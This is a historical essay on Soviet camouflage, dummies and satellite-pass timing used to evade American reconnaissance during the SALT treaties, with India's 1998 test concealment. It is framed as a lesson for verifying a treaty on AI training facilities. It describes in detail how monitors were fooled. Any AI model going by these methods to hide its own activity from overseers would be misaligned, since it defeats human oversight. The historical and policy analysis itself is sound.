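# Soviet camouflage and deception against satellite reconnaissance during strategic arms limitation, and its bearing on the monitoring of AI training facilities

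## Spy satellites and the treaty ban on deliberate concealment

From the early 1960s the Soviet Union tried to hide missile sites and other military works from American reconnaissance satellites. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two US-Soviet agreements that relied on each side's own satellites and other sensors to check compliance, and both banned deliberate concealment from those sensors. The Soviet Union continued to use camouflage, and Americans continued to argue about what it hid. An agreement to limit the training of large AI models could raise a similar problem if its parties had to check compliance by watching AI training facilities from orbit. These facilities are data centers whose chips work together to train such models.

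The Soviet military term for the practice is *maskirovka*, which covers concealment, dummies and deception as well as camouflage. Monitors also need to distinguish denial from deception. Denial means stopping the other side from collecting information, for example by covering an object. Deception means giving the other side false or selected information, for example by building a dummy missile site in plain view. When an object is covered, monitors can often tell that they are missing information, but a dummy that works leads them to a wrong conclusion that looks just like a right one.

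### From film capsules to the KH-11

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in August 1960 with Corona, a satellite that dropped its exposed film to Earth in a capsule. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which manages American reconnaissance satellites, gives Corona's resolution as 8 meters at first and 2 meters after improvements. Resolution means how far apart two objects must be to appear separate in a picture. An average picture covered about 16 by 190 kilometers. The pictures were detailed enough to reveal a missile complex but too coarse to show much about the missile. The film took several days to reach Washington and the imagery analysts, who identify and measure objects in such pictures.

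Gambit, which flew from 1963 to 1984, took detailed photographs. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012), a history from the NRO's research center, puts the first model's resolution at about 60 centimeters. The best resolution of its successor was still secret when the history was written. Gambit photographed selected targets, so it depended on a satellite with wider coverage to find new ones. Its film also returned by capsule, with the same delay of days or longer.

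Hexagon took over the searching from Corona in June 1971. One frame covered a strip roughly 555 kilometers wide and 31 kilometers long, and the satellite was meant to do the work of both Corona and the first Gambit. Its orbit kept the angle of the sun the same from pass to pass, so shadows fell alike in successive pictures, and an analyst could use them to measure an object's height or notice something new at a familiar site. Its weakness was that film came back slowly. Hexagon carried four film capsules for its main cameras, and McDonald and Widlake put the average mission at nearly 130 days. If the operators spaced the capsules evenly, a picture could wait in orbit for about a month before anyone looked at it.

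In August 1968 a Corona satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film came down after the invasion, according to The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance*. The KH-11, which the NRO launched on 19 December 1976, recorded its pictures electronically and sent them by relay satellite to the Washington area within minutes. On President Jimmy Carter's first full day in office, the acting head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) showed him satellite pictures of the previous day's inauguration, according to The Space Review's *Intersections in real time*. The NRO has declassified no technical information about the KH-11, so there are no official figures for its resolution or coverage.

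### Why silos suited counting

Although film satellites were poor at warning of an attack, they were good at counting missile silos, the underground launchers that each hold one missile. A silo never moves, and digging one takes many months and disturbs a lot of ground, so a satellite that misses the work in March has another chance to photograph it in June.

By 1968 American analysts trusted their coverage enough to report flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year. They reasoned that Corona satellites would have photographed any that existed. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history drawn largely from declassified NRO papers, argues that this confidence was key to the treaties that followed. The analysts inferred that complexes absent from the pictures were also absent on the ground, an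 inference that successful concealment would invalidate.

The Interim Agreement, the 1972 SALT accord on offensive missiles, set limits that satellite cameras could check. According to the National Academies' text of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. Neither could enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Soviet Union could have at most 950 submarine missile launchers and 62 modern missile submarines. The agreement limited launchers but not stored missiles, which satellites could not have counted. It also did not cover mobile ICBMs. The American delegation dropped its proposal to ban them and declared instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

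Some of these limits were still hard to check from satellite photographs. For a shaft 5 meters across, for example, a change of 10 to 15 percent is 50 to 75 centimeters, about the smallest separation that the first Gambit could resolve. An analyst would want at least one clear view of the open shaft, and probably several, so a cover over it in the wrong months would spoil the measurement.

Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections. Moscow had long treated foreign inspection as a license to spy, and American officials believed that they could manage without it. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in the intelligence estimates had allowed President Richard Nixon to enter the talks and sign. The talks also helped preserve the Hexagon satellite program. The Nixon administration canceled it in 1969 to save money, but Nixon reversed the decision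 after CIA staff pointed out that the American SALT proposals depended on wide search photography that only Hexagon would supply.

In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that the agency's representative among the treaty planners needed to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do. According to McDonald and Widlake, Helms privately worried that satellite photography might not be enough to catch "Potemkin Village" deceptions meant to get around the missile limits. The NRO's worry about workload proved excessive. According to The Space Review, its planners had allowed for a worst case of six Hexagon and six Gambit missions a year to monitor a treaty. The NRO launched three Hexagons a year in 1972 and 1973, then two a year until 1975.

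### Article V, clause by clause

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, along with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles. The rules on verifying compliance are in Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty, and their wording is nearly identical.

Under paragraph 1, each party is to check compliance with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", within accepted international law. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, such as radars and listening posts. The article does not define the phrase, mention satellites, or specify whether international law permits one country to photograph another from orbit. The American side had planned to state for the record that current practices could continue. In February 1972 the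 Soviet delegation warned that it would reply that the article needed no interpretation. The American agencies then disagreed over whether to pursue the statement, and an NRO officer speculated that without it Moscow might one day challenge the satellites, or ground stations in third countries. The statements attached to the Interim Agreement include nothing on the subject.

Paragraph 2 forbids each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, so long as these operate in accordance with paragraph 1. An attack on a satellite would plainly break this rule, but it was much less clear whether merely developing anti-satellite weapons did.

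Paragraph 3 bars both sides from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", where verification means checking that the other side keeps to the agreement. The ban does not cover accidental obstruction, the hiding of things the agreement does not limit, such as a tank factory, or concealment too weak to impede checking. The paragraph does not mention dummies, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a false silo in the open "conceals" anything.

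The treaty then provides an exemption, under which the obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The idea predated the treaty by well over a year. An NRO debriefing on the round of talks that ended in December 1970, quoted in The Space Review, noted an implied understanding against concealment that departed from established building practices. The exemption would have appealed to a state that already did much of its military work under a roof, because it could go on hiding whatever it habitually hid.

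The text does not list the practices it protects or specify whether a practice belongs to a particular yard or to a whole industry. If one shipyard had always fitted out submarines inside a hall, it is unclear whether another could now build a hall, or whether the first could build a bigger one. The American delegation anticipated this problem. On 20 May 1972, in a statement headed "Covered Facilities", it stressed the importance of Article V for submarines that were fitting out or at berth. The statement was unilateral, so it recorded an American interpretation but did not bind the Soviet Union.

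The exemption also left more work to the monitor. To object to a new cover, the United States needed older pictures of the same kind of work to show that the cover was new, and then had to argue about its purpose, which no picture could show. But because the clause allowed concealment only as part of existing practices, any increase in concealment gave the monitor a reason to look more closely and legitimate grounds for complaint. Disputes over covers and shelters followed.

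### How SALT II widened the ban

Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Article XV repeats the three paragraphs from 1972, including the exemption. The statements attached to the article widen the ban, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces them in its text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979).

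One statement defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or to impede verification. This definition is nearly circular and still depends on intent, although "hinder" seems to set a lower threshold than "impede". Another statement extends the ban to testing, and specifically to hiding which missile goes with which launcher. A third allows each side to encrypt its telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, except where encryption impedes verification of compliance. That exception was bound to be hard to apply, because only the testing side knew what the encrypted channels carried.

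The provision on silos is the strictest. "In addition to" the general duty, neither side could use shelters over ICBM silos that impeded verification. On a plain reading, this closes both loopholes of 1972, because such a shelter was banned even if the concealment was not deliberate or the practice was long-standing.

Besides banning deliberate concealment, SALT II required some differences to be visible. New or converted launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads had to look different on the outside from launchers for other missiles. The treaty also made the limit on silo growth more exact, setting it at 32 percent of internal volume. A silo grows by about that much if it becomes 15 percent wider at the same depth (1.15 squared is about 1.32). But each side could increase the width, the depth or both, and depth is much harder to judge from above.

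### The Standing Consultative Commission

A government that suspected a breach could take it to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up in December 1972. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a short paper from the CIA's files, describes how it worked. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, plus staff and advisers as needed. In May 1976 the Americans were S. N. Graybeal and Brigadier General Frank L. Serio, and their Soviet counterparts were Brigadier General G. I. Ustinov and Victor P. Karpov. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, in sessions that had lasted from two to eleven weeks. Much of the early work was procedural, such as agreeing how to dismantle old launchers so that both sides could be satisfied they were gone, but the agenda also included questions of compliance.

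The commission's regulations made its proceedings private. According to the CIA paper, the American reason for this was that privacy had led to direct and frank exchanges about strategic weapons. A Soviet general could explain a puzzling structure, or quietly have it removed, without publicly backing down. Privacy also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a complaint had led to a good explanation, a change of behavior or nothing.

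The commission's job was to consider questions, but it could not rule on them or send anyone to inspect a site. SALT II later gave it the additional job of discussing "unintended impeding" of verification. The word "unintended" let one side raise a case of concealment without accusing the other of doing it deliberately.

### Two governments that would not name their satellites

Throughout these negotiations, neither government publicly admitted to having reconnaissance satellites. The Soviet Union launched its own under the catch-all name Cosmos and did not disclose their purpose. In the United States, the existence of satellite reconnaissance was a secret that officials called the "fact of". The phrase "national technical means" let both delegations talk about the satellites without mentioning them. When NATO allies began discussing in 1971 whether a SALT agreement would protect such systems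 from interference, the NRO asked that American diplomats be reminded that the subject was off limits.

In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate satellite to be used only, and openly, to check compliance with the treaty. Either side could then have challenged a violation without exposing its secret systems. The US government turned the idea down.

Secrecy kept Soviet planners from learning exactly how much detail the satellites' cameras could resolve. It also made complaints risky, because every accusation gave some clue to how the accuser knew. The Space Review gives an example involving the ABM Treaty, in which a Soviet missile-defense radar near Moscow illuminated an American satellite that was collecting signals. The United States could have treated this as interference, and the State Department wanted to protest. The NRO objected because a protest would have revealed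 to Moscow that the satellite had recorded the radar.

Carter ended the American government's silence about its photoreconnaissance satellites on 1 October 1978, when he spoke publicly of their role in monitoring arms control agreements. He wanted public support for SALT II, and it was hard to ask voters to trust monitoring by satellites that the government would not admit it had.

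## What Soviet manuals taught about hiding missile sites

In September 1961, thirteen months after Corona's first pictures, the Soviet Missile Troops sent to press an article on hiding their launch sites from aircraft and satellites. It appeared in a top secret journal, the Information Bulletin of the Missile Troops. The CIA circulated an English translation, *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops*, in April 1962. The article reports that two American satellites had already returned containers of photographic equipment to Earth. It puts the satellites' altitude at 480 to 650 kilometers and predicts that a model called Samos will search for intercontinental missile sites and other large construction.

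### How the article reached Washington

The CIA's source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who, by the agency's own account, began reporting to it and to Britain's MI6 in April 1961. In *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*, Parkinson (1972) explained to fellow CIA officers why the agency was still using Penkovsky's papers a decade later. Penkovsky had photographed them with a Minox miniature camera. He often visited the home of Marshal Varentsov, who was responsible for tactical missiles, and had full access to the marshal's missile and artillery headquarters. The Soviet authorities caught him in 1962 and shot him in 1963, according to the CIA's *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*. Richard Helms, then the agency's deputy director for plans, had sent the camouflage article to his director with a cover sheet that identified its origin only as a "reliable source".

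Penkovsky also supplied journals in which Soviet generals argued with one another, and American readers had to guess whose view would prevail. But the Bulletin's rules, which appear in the CIA's *Strategic Missile Bulletin* (1962), barred discussion pieces and articles by individual authors. As part of their duties, staffs, schools and research institutes prepared its contents for the generals and officers of the Missile Troops.

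The camouflage article is therefore good evidence of what Soviet missile officers were supposed to do, but weaker evidence of what they did. It still proposed that camouflage begin with construction and urged commanders to insist on it, which suggests that some builders were not yet camouflaging sites from the start.

The camouflage was meant to help the missiles survive a war. According to the article, no site could withstand modern weapons if the enemy knew its coordinates, and intercontinental missiles could not move. Units with shorter-range missiles could change position, but they too would fire their first missiles mainly from sites built in peacetime. No treaty yet limited these weapons, and the sites were unlike the silos that the SALT agreements later counted. Parkinson noted that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles at the time, all at vulnerable sites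 above ground, so the article is mostly about hiding concrete pads.

### The signs that gave a site away

The officers called the features by which an enemy recognizes an installation its "revealing signs", and they sorted these by the sensor that would pick them up. American analysts relied on many of the same signs. In a photograph, according to the CIA translation, the signs of a missile site were:

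- a definite number of launch pads with a regular, standard shape
- a dense network of branching roads with wide turns, many of them dead ends
- large structures, above ground or partly buried
- new cuttings through forest for fences and high-voltage lines
- barracks and small towns close to the pads
- the builders' own plants and work yards
- bulky special equipment standing on the site

Roads show why the signs of a missile site were hard to remove. Long missile trailers need wide turns, and a road that serves only a launch pad ends there. A commander could hide such a road, but the site needed it to operate.

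Radar would pick out some of the same things, such as concrete pads, new settlements and equipment moving along the roads. It would also show storehouses with vertical metal gates, because flat metal standing on level ground can reflect a radar beam straight back to its source. The officers estimated that radar could detect vehicles gathered at a launch site from 50 to 70 kilometers away and missile units on open roads from 30 to 50. Woods gave some protection, but the officers expected new American radars to detect parts of a site among trees from up to 60 kilometers away. These distances are much shorter than a satellite's altitude, so the officers had in mind radar on aircraft, which were already flying along the Soviet border.

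The heat signs were bonfires, industrial fires, and the hot metal pipes of boilers and diesel power plants. The officers wrote that infrared equipment could locate such sources from 600 kilometers or more, given some information about where to look. The Missile Troops were therefore preparing for infrared sensors, which Corona did not have.

### Paint, screens and artificial trees

The first principle was to use the terrain. Technical camouflage was meant to improve on natural cover, and paint was its weakest form. Every main structure at a launch site had to be painted, but the officers warned that paint alone could not conceal an installation. For fixed structures they recommended colors that matched the background or patches that imitated it. They approved of chrome oxide and cobalt green, presumably because these pigments reflect infrared light somewhat as leaves do. On infrared film,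 ordinary green paint can look different from foliage.

They also gave a formula for the size of the patches. If D is the distance to the observer and A is the diameter of a patch, then

A = 5D/3400 = D/680.

The figure of 3,400 seems to come from human eyesight, since a person with normal vision can just make out an object at about 3,400 times its width. The formula makes each patch five times as wide as that minimum. This gives patches about 15 meters wide for an observer 10 kilometers away, but about 700 meters wide for a satellite at 480 kilometers, far larger than any building the soldiers would be painting. The rule suited someone looking out of an airplane and ignored what a lens and film could resolve.

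The officers had much more faith in artificial cover, which they considered the best way to hide equipment, structures and whole sites from aerial reconnaissance. Soldiers were to build a frame of tree trunks and 5-to-6-millimeter wire and hang a screen of green PVC plastic on it. In one method, which the Central Scientific Research Institute No. 26 had tested, soldiers stretched out a wire net with a mesh of 5 or 10 centimeters and cut the plastic sheet into pieces of 15 by 20 centimeters. They then wired each piece to the net around a pebble or bit of wood to keep it from slipping. No more than 30 to 35 percent of the finished screen could be see-through.

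This was slow work. The officers allowed 1 to 2 square meters of plastic sheet for each square meter of screen, which comes to 33 to 67 separate pieces. A screen over a 100-square-meter pad would need several thousand pieces. The officers calculated that the main site of one missile battalion would take 3 to 4 tons of sheet.

Dummy treetops were an alternative to a continuous screen. Each was a wire frame hung with strips of plastic and fixed at least 3 to 4 meters above the surface it hid. A pad of 100 square meters needed 8 to 10 treetops of 7 square meters each, or about 20 of 3.2 square meters. Either set covered roughly 55 to 70 percent of the pad. A camera directly overhead would still record much of the concrete, but as scattered patches instead of the regular shape that came first on the list of signs.

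The hardest thing to hide was a pad with a missile on it. One proposal was to conceal the pad and all the equipment under a sliding camouflage roof 6 to 8 meters above the ground. As the crew raised the missile, the roof would open 5 to 6 meters from the center. The crew would already have hung plastic foliage on the trailer and the lifting boom, so the part of the missile that stuck out would look like a clump of trees. Lightning rods and boiler chimneys were also to be disguised as tall trees.

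Once the builders had finished, living plants were the best cover wherever they could grow, because they worked against cameras, radar and heat sensors. Units could lay turf, sow grass and plant trees, and they could stand trees in tubs on pads and roads. The plastic stayed green all year, and the officers required every unit to change between summer and winter cover without explaining how.

The officers also suggested placing portable haystacks, woodpiles and sheds on the pads and roads. Soldiers had to act out the normal activity around these objects, and a whole dummy site would require much more of this. At night, windows and entrances needed blackout cloth that blocked infrared as well as visible light. For units without the proper cloth, the officers gave a recipe for treating tent cloth with ochre, carbon black and dissolved plastic.

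### Hiding from radar and heat sensors

Hiding a site from radar depended largely on where it was built. The officers wanted sites 50 to 60 kilometers from anything that showed up clearly on radar, such as a lake or a town, because bomber crews could navigate by such landmarks. Launch pads belonged in clearings or at the edges of woods with trees 12 to 20 meters high. Metal doors and walls were to be covered with radar-absorbing material or, failing that, mats of straw, dry twigs or fresh fir branches.

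Landmarks also had to be disguised from radar. Calm water reflects a radar beam away from the aircraft, so a lake looks dark beside the land. To make the lake blend in, groups of 10 to 12 angle reflectors, metal devices that return the beam to its source, were set out. Larger reflectors could produce false echoes around cities, railroad stations and bridges, changing the radar map that a crew used to navigate.

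The officers relied mainly on discipline to hide heat. They banned bonfires during construction and told builders to screen welding and bitumen plants with sheet iron, timber or a double layer of tent cloth. At a working site, units were to shield the exhaust pipes of boilers and diesel engines and use chimneys of brick or reinforced concrete instead of metal. Brick conducts heat poorly, so the outside of a brick chimney stays cooler.

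A shield or brick wall makes a heat source fainter or hides it from some angles, but the boiler burns the same fuel and the hot gas still leaves at the top. A sufficiently sensitive instrument could still find it. The officers seem to have accepted this, since they also recommended building decoy heat sources.

### Cover first, then construction

A site was most at risk of detection during construction, because the builders tore up the terrain and brought in machinery and materials. The officers recommended putting up overhead cover before construction began, so that it would hide the site both while it was being built and once it was in use. Each structure, power line and cable was then to be camouflaged as the builders added it.

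The rule had two gaps. Soldiers could put up the cover only after they had selected the area and cleared it of trees and brush, so the clearing took place in the open. And if the assembly work made early cover impractical, the builders could wait until they had finished to put it up.

The instructions also called for depots, vehicle parks and workers' housing to be at least 2 to 3 kilometers from the battalion's main site and under natural cover. Builders were to finish the roads before bringing in materials and equipment, and to camouflage the dead-end roads as they built them. Anything typical of a missile site, such as curved sections for storage bunkers or tanks for fuel and oxidizer, was to arrive at night or under cover. Some construction was also to be done at night. The officers did not suggest planning work around the passes of particular satellites, a subject that General Sozinov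 took up in 1966.

Separating a depot from its launch pad was a weak defense against satellites. A depot 3 kilometers from the pad would usually appear in the same Corona picture, and an analyst who noticed the depot had to search only about 28 square kilometers around it to find the pad. The separation would have worked better against a low-flying aircraft, which photographs a narrower strip.

The officers admitted that camouflage from the outset would bring "some increase in the cost of the installation" and take more labor, materials and time, but they gave no figures. They promised that it would effectively conceal the sites from every kind of air reconnaissance, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning about paint. They also did not explain how to disguise a long, straight forest cutting for a fence or a power line, though they listed such cuttings among the signs that reveal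 a site.

The rule about early cover became relevant again under the 1972 exemption for current construction practices. If Soviet builders had followed the Bulletin, Moscow could argue that they had been using overhead cover at missile sites for more than ten years. But it could hardly produce a top secret journal as proof, and the Americans could not quote the journal without discussing what Penkovsky had given them.

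### Who was responsible

The Bulletin distinguished unit camouflage from operational camouflage. Unit camouflage hid a particular site and its equipment, and the missile troops and construction units did it themselves. The commander of the missile unit that would occupy the site was responsible for it and had to make the builders comply, which meant imposing delays on construction organizations that had their own work to finish. The missile regiment's engineer was the chief organizer, and specialist engineers helped with complicated jobs.

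Operational camouflage hid a whole grouping of missile units and misled the enemy about where it was. It applied to rail movements, warhead depots, factories and radio traffic, and included dummy deployments and false information for the enemy's spies. The General Staff and the Main Staff of the Missile Troops drew up the plan, and specially assigned units carried it out. Most of the deception took place at this level, while unit camouflage was largely concealment.

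*Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) quotes the Soviet writers Chuyev and Mikhaylov, who held that operational camouflage works only if the troops keep up their tactical camouflage. Later Soviet writing usually added a strategic level above the operational one. In a Soviet article on camouflage against reconnaissance from space, translated by the CIA (1974), the headquarters of a military district or a separate air defense army planned the camouflage for a large formation.

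It is less clear whether one central body ran all this. *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985) found that wartime doctrine set no standard organization. The chief of engineers might handle a simple case, while the chief of staff could form a special group of officers for a bigger operation. The Supreme High Command and the General Staff planned strategic deception. A Soviet definition in *An Historical Investigation of Soviet Strategic Deception* (George) likewise leaves the decision on strategic deception to the Supreme High Command, and none of these arrangements required a permanent deception agency.

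The best-known claim that the General Staff had a chief directorate for strategic maskirovka comes from Suvorov (2012), in *Inside the Soviet Army*, first published in 1982. "Viktor Suvorov" was the pseudonym of a defector who, according to the foreword, was under sentence of death, so his first readers could not easily check what posts he had held or what he could have seen. The 1961 article assigns planning to the General Staff and does not mention such a directorate, but the General Staff could have set one up later. Suvorov's account fits the Soviet habit of planning deception at the top. However, he gives only his word for the directorate's name, size and powers, whereas Penkovsky supplied photographs of documents.

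*Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981* draws on the memoirs of Ladislav Bittman, a defector from Czechoslovak intelligence, for the principle that false information has to match reality, or what people already believe, at least partly. Bittman had worked in disinformation, and one of his examples, from 1963, involves the Czechoslovak general staff. He is a useful source on how a Soviet ally planted false stories, but he has no special authority on who in Moscow planned the camouflage of missile sites.

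## Timing work to avoid satellite passes

A missile on a trailer needs cover only while a satellite can photograph it. A commander who knows when the satellite will arrive can keep the missile in its shed until the satellite has gone, instead of building a screen. Soviet forces had a central system for warning of satellite passes by early 1968, and India timed its preparations for a nuclear test the same way thirty years later.

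### Why a pass can be forecast

A satellite with its engine off follows a path that depends almost entirely on gravity. The plane of its orbit stays nearly fixed in space while the Earth turns underneath, so anyone who has measured the orbit can calculate where the satellite will be several days later. For a circular orbit, the time for one revolution is

T = 2π √(a³/μ)

where a is the satellite's distance from the center of the Earth and μ, which expresses the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². A satellite at an altitude of 275 kilometers is about 6,653 kilometers from the center, and the formula gives 5,400 seconds, or 90 minutes.

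The Earth turns a quarter of a degree each minute, or 22.5 degrees during a 90-minute orbit, so each ground track lies that far west of the last. The distance between tracks is about 2,500 kilometers at the equator but only about 1,400 kilometers at 56 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Moscow, because lines of longitude converge toward the poles. A Hexagon frame, 555 kilometers wide, would cover about 40 percent of the distance at that latitude. Operators choose an orbital period that makes the tracks drift from day to day, so that the camera eventually covers the rest.

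Hexagon's orbit brought the satellite over at about the same local time each day, which kept the shadows in its pictures alike but also made it easy for a Soviet commander to remember when his site might be photographed.

Forecasts of a low satellite's passes become less accurate over time because thin air slows the satellite and its operators can fire its engine. An error of one second in the orbital period grows to 48 seconds after 48 orbits, or three days, which hardly matters to someone covering a launcher. Measuring the orbit is not difficult. Amateurs had tracked American reconnaissance satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars, according to *India evaded sypsats* (Thomson, 1998).

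### Three days' warning

Sozinov (1974) gives the most detailed Soviet description of the method. The general wrote the article in 1966, and the CIA translated it in 1974. It appeared in *Military Thought (USSR)*, in a secret edition for officers from division commander upward. Sozinov drew on the experience of the Moscow Air Defense District, where he served as chief of staff.

A network that tracked objects in space could predict a satellite pass several days ahead. Sozinov wanted the forecast to reach the command posts of air defense formations up to three days before the pass, large units two days before, and individual units no later than one day before. The forecast had to give the date, the time, the satellite's altitude and the coordinates of the points it would cross in each unit's area. Duty crews at the command posts then used globes, maps and plotting boards to work out what this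 meant for their own sites.

Each unit already had a camouflage plan and used the forecast to time it. When a photographic satellite was due, soldiers covered their equipment and limited the movement of people and vehicles, while others acted out normal work at dummy positions. When a satellite that recorded radio signals was due, crews switched off any radar or very short-wave transmitter that was not performing a combat task. They also put off servicing that required transmitting, and did not transmit with new models.

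Sozinov was partly describing existing practice and partly calling for improvements. The central reporting system existed by early 1968, according to Katyshkin and Pavlikov (1976), in *Military Thought (USSR)*, another CIA translation from the same journal. They wanted major installations to rehearse once or twice a month, with someone checking the quality of the work. For ground troops, they added that soldiers should put back camouflage removed for an exercise or repairs, and that bases should turn off their main lights if the satellite came over at night.

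American eavesdroppers began to pick up a nationwide version of the system soon afterward. *Breakout*, a top secret 1976 RAND Corporation draft by Harris, dates the start of this version, called OMEGA, to 1969–1971. It combined control of radio emissions with protection against observation. When the first Hexagon satellite flew in 1971, OMEGA's operators immediately recorded its basic mission and the width of its pictures. Their conversations suggested that they had known about it in advance.

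Harris also thought that OMEGA had started early enough to count as an existing practice under the 1972 agreements. That is debatable, since an order to switch off a radar does not seem to be a construction or overhaul practice. The agreements probably did not limit most of what OMEGA hid, so their ban on concealment would not have applied to it anyway.

### What stopping work could hide

Timing work around satellite passes is practical for anything that can move, stop or fall silent for a few minutes. A convoy can wait in a wood, a test crew can delay a launch, and an operator can turn off a radar so that it emits no signal. A satellite at 275 kilometers is above the horizon for at most about eight minutes, so each interruption is short.

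This method cannot hide roads, excavations or finished buildings, because they are still there when the satellite passes over. Sozinov called roads the main revealing feature of large air defense sites. Soldiers could hide short stretches, but attempts to hide longer ones generally failed. Builders can stop digging during a pass, but they cannot refill the hole each time. Vehicles can drive away beforehand but may leave tracks.

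Sozinov's air defense crews guarded the country's airspace around the clock, and almost all their training used equipment that transmitted. He therefore wanted some radars to keep working during a pass, mainly obsolete types whose signals gave away less. Restrictions on the newer sets made them harder to operate and, he admitted, ultimately affected the units' combat readiness. He gave no figures for the hours of training lost. Each new satellite must have increased the burden by adding more interruptions.

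### How the Americans upset the timetable

Soviet officers knew from forecasts when a satellite would pass, but they had to work out for themselves what it carried. Sozinov attributed the photography to "Samos" satellites, although the Americans had abandoned the photographic Samos programs by 1965. His mistake did no harm because his troops covered their equipment anyway, but later mistakes about a satellite's purpose could have serious consequences.

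Soviet crews hid some equipment from Gambit satellites but left it out for Hexagon, whose photographs were less sharp. Robert Perry writes in the second part of *Breakout* that when the Americans flew a Gambit in an orbit normally used by Hexagon, the change apparently confused the Soviet trackers, and Gambit photographed equipment and activities that the Soviets had previously concealed. The Americans had exchanged the two orbits twice by late 1976. From 1975, however, Soviet trackers could readily tell the satellites apart, so the trick may not have worked for long.

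Keeping satellites in orbit for more of the year also helped, by leaving fewer days without coverage. Perry expected about 120 days of Gambit coverage and 180 of Hexagon a year from 1977. The recent gaps with neither satellite in orbit had been short and totaled only 60 to 90 days a year. He thought this made large construction projects hard to conceal. He was less confident about mobile missiles, because Soviet crews could hide them by using the satellite timetable together with darkness and cloud, which covered 60 percent of the country on average.

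Because the KH-11 did not depend on a limited supply of film returned to Earth in capsules, an analyst who noticed something odd could ask for another image before the scene had changed much. Commercial operators now work in a similar way. For example, The Space Review reproduces a Maxar image, transmitted soon after it was taken, of Russian bombers that Ukrainian drones had destroyed.

For the KH-11's first year or so, Moscow may also not have known that it was a reconnaissance satellite. Covault (2016), in *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week’s Decision to Sit on One*, recalls hearing this in early 1977 from General David Jones of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted Covault's magazine to hold a story about the satellite. Jones said intercepted conversations showed that the Soviets took it for an advanced weather satellite. They were therefore leaving silo doors open and new aircraft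 uncovered during its passes, he said, and the Americans were seeing details of warheads for the first time.

### The sale of the KH-11 manual

According to American officials, William Kampiles, a 23-year-old former CIA watch officer, ended this advantage. He met Soviet military intelligence officers four times in Athens in early 1978. ClearanceJobs reports that he asked for $10,000 for the satellite's technical manual and accepted $3,000. According to Judge Cummings's summary on appeal, the first count of the indictment charged him with delivering the cover, table of contents and first section of copy No. 155 on 23 February. Kampiles later boasted in a letter to a friend at the CIA that he had conned the Soviets. The friend eventually turned the letter in, and a court convicted Kampiles of espionage that November.

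Officials quoted in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual* (Wilson, 1978) said that Moscow had classed the KH-11 as a non-photographic satellite until it bought the manual, and that Soviet crews had since been moving some weapons out of the satellite's view as it passed. Wilson gave the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, and the Backfire bomber as examples of weapons that could easily be moved. Intelligence specialists called the loss a disaster. Other officials replied that silos and submarines under construction could not be moved, so the United States could still check the weapons that SALT limited.

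It is uncertain how much Moscow learned from the manual. Wilson's officials admitted that the manual might not be the only reason for the new concealment. U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1980) pointed out that nobody outside the two intelligence services could judge whether the Soviets had failed to recognize the satellite. Jones's remarks are useful because he made them a year before the sale, when nobody needed to explain a leak. But he was trying to stop a story, and Covault published his recollection almost four decades later. On balance, the mistake seems plausible. The KH-11 flew about 240 kilometers higher than Hexagon and dropped no film capsules, so it did not behave like the camera satellites that Soviet trackers knew.

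The Americans could not easily redesign a satellite to make the manual obsolete. In 1985, a prosecutor confirmed in court that the KH-11 still worked as the manual described, according to The Washington Post's *Satellite Unchanged From Manual Bought by Soviets, U.S. Officials Say*.

### India's nuclear tests of 1998

In 1995, American analysts saw preparations for an underground nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Rajasthan desert. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Indian officials satellite pictures of the vehicles and equipment that had revealed the preparations. India learned from this what the analysts looked for. It suspended the preparations. When it resumed them in 1998, crews worked at night and returned heavy machinery to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under nets and the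 cables under sand and plants.

India operated its own satellites and knew how to predict the passes of others. An Indian defense scientist told Geospatial World that there was "considerable information" about where each satellite was and when it would pass. U. R. Rao, an Indian space scientist, told The Week (2018) that the essentials were secrecy and minimal activity at the site.

Thomson reconstructed the timetable of passes from published orbits for three KH-11-type satellites and two Lacrosse satellites, whose radar works through cloud and darkness. He found that the days before the test had gaps of more than three hours in coverage, usually two a day. The longest lasted seven and three-quarter hours, from about 2:15 a.m. to 10:00 a.m. Indian time, which would have given a night crew plenty of time to tidy up. India set off its devices at 3:44 p.m. on 11 May, about an hour and three-quarters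 after one satellite had passed and two and a half hours before the next.

May was also a good month for hiding vehicle tracks. Indian press reports quoted by Thomson say that sandstorms obscured the site and soon erased tire marks, which would otherwise have remained however carefully the work was timed.

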